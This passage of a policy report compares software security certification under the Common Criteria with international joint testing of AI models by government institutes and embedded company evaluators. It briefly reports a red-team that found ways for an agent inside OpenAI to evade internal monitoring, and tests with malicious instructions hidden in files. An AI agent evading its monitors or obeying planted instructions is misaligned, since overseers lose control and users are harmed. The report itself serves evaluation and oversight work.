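A country can therefore score well without recognising any foreign certificate, and one that has signed a recognition arrangement can rank at the bottom. The figure of less than 30% is some evidence about cross-border enforcement, but very little about recognition. The researchers relied on public documents up to 31 August 2026 and counted an arrangement as absent if they found no evidence of it.

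A better indicator of recognition would record whether a government has agreed to accept foreign AI test results, which assessors it has listed, and how many certificates it has accepted. Qiao and colleagues seem not to expect such agreements soon. They recommend that countries first compare methods and run evaluations together, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results.

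## Common Criteria and the acceptance of foreign software security certificates

Governments have accepted one another's security certificates for software and chips for more than twenty years. They do so under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which covers products tested against the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing claims about a product's security. The CCRA is probably the closest existing model for accepting foreign tests of AI, because it deals with software that changes often and may have hidden flaws. In 2014 its members sharply reduced what they had to accept from one another.

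### From a vendor's claim to a certificate

Suppose a Swedish company wants to sell a firewall to government agencies in several countries. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator to describe roughly this process:

1. The company writes a security target, a document that specifies which parts of the product it wants evaluated and what security they provide. It may have to take its requirements from a protection profile, a shared list for all products of that type.
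2. A licensed laboratory, which the company chooses and pays, sets up the firewall by following the company's own instructions. It then tests the claims and searches for vulnerabilities.
3. A national certifier, often part of a government cybersecurity agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.
4. Other members accept the certificate, up to an agreed limit.

The tests can be concrete. For example, if a firewall's security target lists twelve encryption options, an evaluator connects to the firewall and may find that only nine work.

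The traditional measure of how closely a laboratory examines a product is the evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7. At EAL2 the laboratory works mainly from design documents and its own tests, while at EAL4 it also examines source code. A higher level means more scrutiny of the vendor's claims, but those claims may be modest. For example, Anderson and Fuloria point out in *Certification and Evaluation* that Microsoft had Windows NT evaluated for computers without disks, a setup few customers would have wanted.

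The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has 18 members that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and 18 that only accept them, according to CCRA's *Common Criteria* page. Britain moved to the second group in 2019. According to CCRA's *News and Events*, Britain's cybersecurity agency thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and saw little demand for it.

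Checa's *Common Criteria Statistics 2024* reports that laboratories completed 382 certifications in 2024, 88 fewer than in the record year of 2023. The research project sec-certs had 6,788 certificates in its dataset in August 2026, but that number seems to include expired ones. Certificates normally stay on the CCRA's list for five years, so at the 2024 rate a little under 2,000 would be current.

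### Why members cut back recognition in 2014

Before the change, members accepted certificates up to EAL4, according to atsec (2012), a company that runs testing laboratories. Members ratified a new version of the arrangement on 8 September 2014. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's certifier, describes two main kinds of product certificate that members still accept:

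- Certificates up to EAL2, which can also cover the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws.
- Certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together, provided that the evaluation follows it exactly.

A vendor can still obtain an EAL4 certificate, but without a collaborative profile other members need to accept only the part up to EAL2.

Distrust was part of the problem. Gerald Krummeck, who headed atsec's German laboratory, wrote in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (atsec, 2012) that some countries had apparently stopped trusting other countries' certificates at levels they used to accept. US officials had also found that two laboratories could reach very different results on the same product, depending on what they chose to measure. Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* adds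 that vendors routinely waited years for American certificates, and that the US programme's director called the old evaluations more of a paperwork exercise than a test.

The levels also meant different things for different products. A presentation at the smart-card conference CARDIS in 2012 noted that EAL4 might not mean quite the same for a smart card as for a larger product. It also called the new policy a "retreat to EAL2" for most products. A laboratory can examine a small chip in great detail, but the same effort covers much less of an operating system.

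Collaborative profiles were meant to solve this by specifying which tests every laboratory should run. According to CCRA (2012), all members supported the idea at a September 2012 meeting, although two objected to the EAL2 limit for everything else.

Krummeck thought that standard tests would make evaluations worse, just as a doctor would do worse if allowed to diagnose only the diseases on a checklist. A reader replied that the old process was so slow that laboratories evaluated products vendors no longer sold, and that the new process would not weaken the search for vulnerabilities.

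Patel's account partly supports Krummeck. In profile-based evaluations, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tests whether an attacker with basic abilities could exploit them. It also tests requirements mostly one at a time, so it can miss a flaw that appears only when two functions interact. But the deeper evaluations missed serious flaws too. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, cite ROCA, which let attackers work out secret keys from public ones in products certified at high levels.

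### Who gained and who lost

Vendors selling ordinary products to the US government probably gained the most. The US certifier had already replaced assurance levels with profiles by 2014, and it evaluated Samsung's Galaxy S4 and S5 phones in time for their release. Members that distrusted foreign certificates also gained, because they no longer had to accept EAL4 evaluations they could not check.

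The work of laboratories that specialised in deeper evaluations lost some of its value abroad, which gave Krummeck a commercial reason to object. Buyers who wanted more than EAL2 had to decide for themselves whether to trust a foreign laboratory. Some vendors faced two sets of demands. atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) reports that one vendor told a laboratory it was getting two certificates from a single evaluation, because one country insisted on the profile's exact requirements and another allowed more. The vendor did some extra work but did not have to pay for two full evaluations.

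The 2014 change also removed a reason to do some safety work. A vendor has less reason to pay a laboratory to read its source code if its foreign customers no longer have to accept an EAL4 certificate. But a buyer comparing two firewalls certified against the same profile knows that both went through the same tests.

### Whether vendors choose easy laboratories

A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from existing issuers follow its certifier through an evaluation. Members then periodically reassess one another's certifiers. Each certifier supervises its laboratories, which also need accreditation. These checks should limit the kind of shopping for lenient assessors that damaged Europe's system for medical devices.

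Because vendors choose and pay the laboratory, they still have an incentive to shop for a lenient one. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, report that strict laboratories complained of losing business, and that they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. The complaints are some evidence of shopping, although a slow or expensive laboratory might also blame its high standards for lost business. The lack of known revocations could mean that certifiers are too lenient, or that they correct weak laboratories earlier, for example by sending back their reports.

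Vendors can also choose the country where they seek certification. Those in an article by the laboratory atsec mentioned time, the assurance levels on offer and a belief that only American rules counted as reasons for their choice. One had taken a more difficult route because its customers wanted a particular assurance level. But other vendors may have wanted leniency without saying so, since they are unlikely to admit that to a laboratory.

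The clearest case of forum shopping involves a government. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. Anderson and Fuloria report that the French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could not challenge the evaluation without casting doubt on its own system of licensed laboratories, so it let the proposals through. This is the critics' account of a diplomatic dispute, but if it is right, the French chose the laboratory for its nationality rather than its leniency.

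A scandal over card payment terminals in Britain shows what can happen when a product is evaluated but not certified. The banks' trade association advertised the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". The protection profile for such terminals required that attacking one cost at least $25,000, but researchers tapped customers' PINs on one model by cutting a small hole in the case and inserting a paperclip. Patel calls that terminal certified, but Murdoch and colleagues found that a licensed laboratory had evaluated it and no government body had certified it. The association would not say which laboratory it was, so nobody could hold the laboratory to account.

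The research project's data could help settle how common shopping is, because it links certificates to vulnerabilities found later. A researcher could check whether products evaluated by one laboratory have more flaws than similar products evaluated by another. The comparison would need to account for popularity, since more people look for flaws in popular products.

### When a patch makes the certificate out of date

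A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. If the vendor of a certified firewall releases a security patch, an agency must either install it and run a version the certificate doesn't cover, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. This choice can be difficult because US defence rules require certified products in certain systems unless the agency obtains a waiver.

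The CCRA has rules for such changes, called assurance continuity.

| What has changed | What the vendor does | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|
| A small part of the product, with little effect on security | Describes the change and its effects | The certifier reviews the description and can add the new version to the certificate |
| Something that matters to security | Applies for a new evaluation, reusing earlier evidence | The laboratory tests what the change may have affected |
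| Only the attackers' knowledge | Asks for a reassessment of the same version | The laboratory repeats its search for vulnerabilities |

The rules are sensible, but the reviews are slow. If a vendor issues a patch every month and each review takes three months, the latest certified version will always be about three patches old. Patel finds that approvals are much slower than attackers, and that some agencies therefore run patched but uncertified products while others run certified products with known vulnerabilities. There are no good figures for how many do each.

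Administrators can also leave the certified configuration without noticing, for example by switching on an old encryption option for one customer. Patel recommends a command that shows them whether the product is still in that configuration. Some vendors already offer tools for this. Such a command would not make a patched version certified, but the agency would at least know what it was running.

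The certificates that members accept can cover a vendor's procedures for fixing flaws, which is useful evidence that the vendor will issue patches but not that any particular patch is safe. In 2017 members also decided to move certificates to an archive after five years. This removes very old certificates but does little about a product that needs a patch in the second month after certification.

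### Why Europe could agree on more

Several European governments had a separate agreement, SOG-IS, that went further than the CCRA. Its 2010 version (SOG-IS, 2010) has an annex on technical domains, which are groups of similar products for which members accept certificates at higher levels. The first domain was smart cards and similar devices. According to BSI, only the certifiers of Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands initially qualified to issue these certificates.

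A small group could agree on more partly because it had only four certifiers to trust, all experienced with the same kind of product. The chips were also similar enough for specialists to share methods of attacking them. Laboratories, manufacturers and governments met regularly to update these methods, so laboratories could learn from attacks that others had discovered. The CCRA's members hoped to copy this arrangement for other products when they planned their collaborative profiles.

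The EUCC has replaced SOG-IS within the EU. The scheme has applied in all member states since February 2025 under an EU regulation. Its two levels are based on how strong an attacker the laboratory considers. In the text that Glama reproduces, "substantial" covers the two lowest of five grades of vulnerability analysis and "high" covers the other three. EAL2 requires the second-lowest grade, so "substantial" roughly matches what CCRA members accept without a joint profile, and "high" goes beyond it.

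By mid-2026, France was issuing certificates in the upper range of assurance levels. The sec-certs *Common Criteria* search page lists French certificates from May and June at EAL4 and EAL5, with additions, for chip software used in identity documents.

The EU scheme also handles patches better. A vendor can have its patching process assessed along with the product, and then release a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still reviewing it. This resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical AI, although the certificate still refers to a named version of the product.

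EU law requires member states to accept one another's EUCC certificates, but it can't oblige Japan or the United States to accept them. In March 2025, the CCRA agreed rules for running its system alongside the EUCC, and Sweden's certifier, CSEC, has written procedures based on them. Patel thinks the American and European methods could still converge, coexist or split into regional systems.

### What would work for AI models

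The Common Criteria could already cover much of the hardware and software around an AI model. To stop thieves from copying its model, a developer needs secure servers, access controls and encryption, which laboratories know how to test. A certificate for these would be evidence of how well the model is protected against theft, but not of what it does when someone uses it.

The model itself is harder to evaluate because a protection profile works best as a list of specific checks. An evaluator can test whether a firewall rejects an obsolete encryption protocol by trying to connect with it. But a requirement that a chatbot must not help anyone build a weapon covers an endless number of possible conversations, and a model that refuses a request may comply when it is reworded. Patel notes that a learned component's typical failures can't be specified in advance and have to be discovered, and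 that nobody yet knows what a security requirement for such a component should contain.

Updates would also be harder to certify. An engineer can often show that a firewall patch changes only one function, so the certifier can leave the rest alone. Further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the developer never meant to touch. Describing the change would not rule this out, so someone would have to repeat the tests. Automated tests may be quick to repeat, but tests that need weapons experts or months of attempted attacks would take as long as an ordinary evaluation. If an evaluation took six months and the developer replaced the model every two, the certified model would be three versions out of date when the certificate was issued.

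Cloud services make it hard even to tell which version a customer is using. A firewall is in the agency's own building, but an AI developer usually runs its model on its own servers and can change it without the customer doing anything. Patel suggests certifying the process that produces each version and testing samples, or certifying a stable core and letting the rest change. No national certifier has a workable way to do either for ordinary software.

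The arrangements among certifiers would be easier to copy. Like the smart-card specialists, a few experienced institutes could share attack methods for one type of test, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks, once they know they get similar results for the same model. A government could also review each laboratory's work before a developer advertised the results, a check that the payment terminals lacked.

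The CCRA's members accepted EAL4 certificates before discovering that some members did not trust them. This supports Qiao and colleagues' advice to run evaluations together before recognising results. Countries without their own experts would still depend on countries that have them, as the 18 members that issue no certificates do now.

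## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Nine countries and the EU have been evaluating AI models together since 2024, though they do not formally recognise one another's results. Each has a public institute or office that tests advanced models, and these bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

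The network's members compare methods, run tests together and publish guidance. The network does not certify models, and developers do not need its approval to release them. The EU's AI Office can also enforce the AI Act against developers, but that power comes from EU law.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes a scientific group that studies how to measure models and lets others decide whether a model is safe enough.

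Britain is coordinating the network in 2026. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), members had agreed by February that evaluators should set a clear objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the result is. They had not agreed on which details to keep secret, or on how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. Members met again in Seoul in July, around the time they completed their first guidance document. They will next concentrate on AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

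### Three joint exercises

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three joint exercises that the network had published by October 2026, the latest from July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), one of them in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
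| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful and borderline requests in ten languages, with over 6,000 new translations | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
| Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles | Britain, the EU, Australia |

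The February exercise also had a cybersecurity part. Britain ran it, and France contributed a benchmark. The United States did not join the July exercise.

In the pilot, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The language exercise found smaller differences in safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. Attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions worked best, especially in languages other than English.

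The agents scored lower, handling about 46% and 23% of their tasks safely on average. These tasks included requests to commit fraud, harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and harmless requests that could lead a careless agent to leak information. The two sets of scores are not comparable because the models and tasks differed. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or doing it badly, so the score partly measured competence.

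In the Farsi tests, one agent appeared safer at protecting sensitive information than it did in English. The Canadian annotators concluded that it was often not capable enough in Farsi to carry out the malicious instructions, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

The 2025 exercises are weak evidence on whether two institutes working separately would reach the same verdict, because the institutes mostly divided the work between them. In the language exercise, the testers ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run. Japan and Australia used Singapore's settings with small differences in the computing environment. In the hacking tests, the three institutes ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings.

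### Which choices moved the scores

The hacking tests were partly an experiment on testing methods, and the institutes changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the two models E and F in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle.

| Choice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model E solved 67.5% of the puzzles in one set and 10.5% in the other |
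| Prompt | Telling Model E to reason step by step lowered its score on the easier set to 62% |
| Tools | Removing one tool lowered scores a little, but the models used many times more computation to work around the loss |
| Temperature (how random the output is) | Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's score on the easier set by about 39% and barely affected Model F |
| Length of each attempt | Doubling the maximum made almost no difference |
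| Number of attempts | On the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model E solved 39 in some attempts but not others, and Model F 45 |

The prompt and the tools had no significant effect in a statistical model of all the runs, so those two rows deserve less weight than the others. The result on length may already be out of date, since stronger models can make better use of more time. Even careful readers could misread the temperature result, because the list of key findings at the end of the evaluation report swaps the two models.

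Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable models might have worked around these faults, but the scores probably understate what both models could do.

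The choice of grader can matter as much as any of these settings. Evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader, since people are slow and expensive. In the language exercise, Japanese annotators read 400 answers from one model and found 81 unacceptable. The automatic grader caught 41 of those, so the failure rate was 20% when people graded the answers and 10% when the model did. For the other model tested, the automatic grader caught 11 of the 30 unacceptable answers. It typically missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the agent tests, Seah and colleagues found that automatic grades differed from human grades on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

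Human annotators also disagree. The French annotator thought one answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while the English annotator thought a very similar answer was not. Laws sometimes differ between countries too. One request in the language exercise involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which is no longer under copyright in Canada, and the Canadian annotators pointed out that some requests meant to test misuse were invalid there.

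### One model, two verdicts

Suppose two governments agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Their institutes test the same model with the same prompt, tools and grader, but the first gives the model one attempt at each task, while the second gives it ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 30, and has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of the other 50. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving each of those 50 tasks at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

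| Tasks | Number | Expected solved, one attempt | Expected solved, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sometimes solved | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Never solved | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 65 |

The first institute reports 30% and clears the model, while the second reports 65% and calls for safeguards. Neither has made a mistake. It is realistic to assume that half the tasks fall in the middle group, because Models E and F solved many puzzles only some of the time.

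Whether a government needs to know a model's success rate on one attempt or over many depends on the attacker it has in mind. Someone trying to break into a stolen laptop can have the model keep trying all night, while someone attacking a guarded network may get only one attempt before an alarm goes off.

The second institute's records are also more useful to the first than the first's are to the second. If the second institute kept the result of every attempt, anyone can average them to recover the 30%. But the first institute's single attempt per task can't show whether the model reliably solves 30 of the 100 tasks or has a 30% chance of solving each one. In the latter case, the model would solve about 97 tasks if given ten attempts at each, rather than 30.

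### Whether a regulator could rely on another's evaluation

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) would help with part of this problem. It recommends that evaluators record the number of attempts, the temperature, the company serving the model and whether the developer's safeguards were switched off. It also recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, because a prompt may work well only on the questions used to tune it.

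The guidance requires the same grading whenever evaluators compare models, but allows different prompts if the aim is to measure the most each model can do. This is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance. However, two institutes could both follow the guidance and get different scores.

The document covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out agents, deliberate attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a frontier model would care most about these subjects.

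The best argument for accepting foreign evaluations is that few institutes can do them. Only Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading instructions. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation, and the published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

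Repeating every test would also waste effort. If ten institutes each tested a model for three weeks before its release, one after another, the developer would wait 30 weeks. If they all tested it at once, many more people would have access to the unreleased model and the most sensitive test questions. Developers decide who sees their unreleased models, so an institute without access may have to rely on another institute's report.

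Secrecy is the most practical objection. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's institute, proposes that evaluators report enough for others to understand and trust a result. But UK AISI notes that the proposal would also withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on biological weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. There are good reasons for this, but a foreign regulator would be least able to check results in these areas and so would have to rely most on trust.

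A European regulator may also reasonably want a second opinion when an American institute clears an American company's model, because national interests are involved. The American institute, part of NIST, promised in February 2026 to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement, though any government body might say the same.

Common software makes results easier to compare, but faults that every institute shares are harder to notice. If every institute uses the same benchmark with the same misnamed file, they will all underestimate the model, and their agreement will look reassuring. The automatic graders in the July exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government that relied on them for those languages would carry their errors into its own results.

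A regulator could therefore accept some foreign results today, especially evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, which is much easier to accept than evidence that it lacks one. If the British institute shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, an Australian official needs to see the records but hardly needs to repeat the test. If the model fails the British test, the official learns only that one team did not succeed with the tools, prompts and number of attempts it used. Before relying on that result, Australia should at least rerun a sample of the tasks and add some of its own. A more formal arrangement would also require the institutes to inspect one another's work, as software security certifiers do.

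### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now have more access to a frontier developer than the joint exercises required. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has had six staff working inside Anthropic since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November.

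| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

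This kind of access can reveal problems that no test of a finished model would find. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on three weeks of work by one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The two researchers found several ways for an agent inside OpenAI to avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their work began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

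An evaluator with the right to publish its conclusions may still be unable to publish the evidence behind them. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

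Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

Outside assessments also serve different purposes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some are meant less to check a developer's safety claims than to add specialist knowledge or extra staff during busy periods of testing. A government reading an assessor's report would need to know which purpose the assessment served.

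One report could probably serve several governments as evidence. The facts about OpenAI's monitoring are the same in Brussels, London and Sacramento, and OpenAI would have to explain its systems only once. Medical device regulators already share audits of manufacturers in this way, but they jointly approve the auditors, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators.

To rely on such a report, governments would need at least the unredacted version, under a duty of confidentiality, and a say in what the evaluators examine. They would also need to monitor how much depends on a few organisations. METR now works inside both companies, so if it missed a type of risk, several governments could miss that risk at two leading developers.

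### Proposals for an international body

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, the campaigners and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 about enforcing the AI Act also asked them to back the board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board in financial regulation. A similar body for AI could ask the institutes to agree on the number of attempts, or on which government tests which model first. Settling a dispute between two institutes would require more authority than the network has now.

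The EU is also renewing its push for a global agreement on AI. Citing the *Financial Times*, Uuk reports that the EU hopes for a better reception after the Democrats' election victory. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees a chance to discuss global governance with Congress but expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen is raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and will probably happen again. An early treaty that includes the United States seems unlikely, because President Trump remains in office and the EU has so far failed to persuade him.

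*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), an older proposal, suggested building an agency from the institutes' network. The network would start with joint evaluations and agreed safeguards, then monitor whether each country enforced them, and finally pilot inspections of data centres. Countries whose rules the agency had not certified would be unable to import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, but it depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make.

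Members of the network have run evaluations together and published common guidance, which completes some of the first steps in Belfield's plan. The next step would be much harder because members would have to let outsiders judge how well they regulate their own companies. The members have since removed "safety" from the network's name, and their first guidance does not cover how to interpret results.
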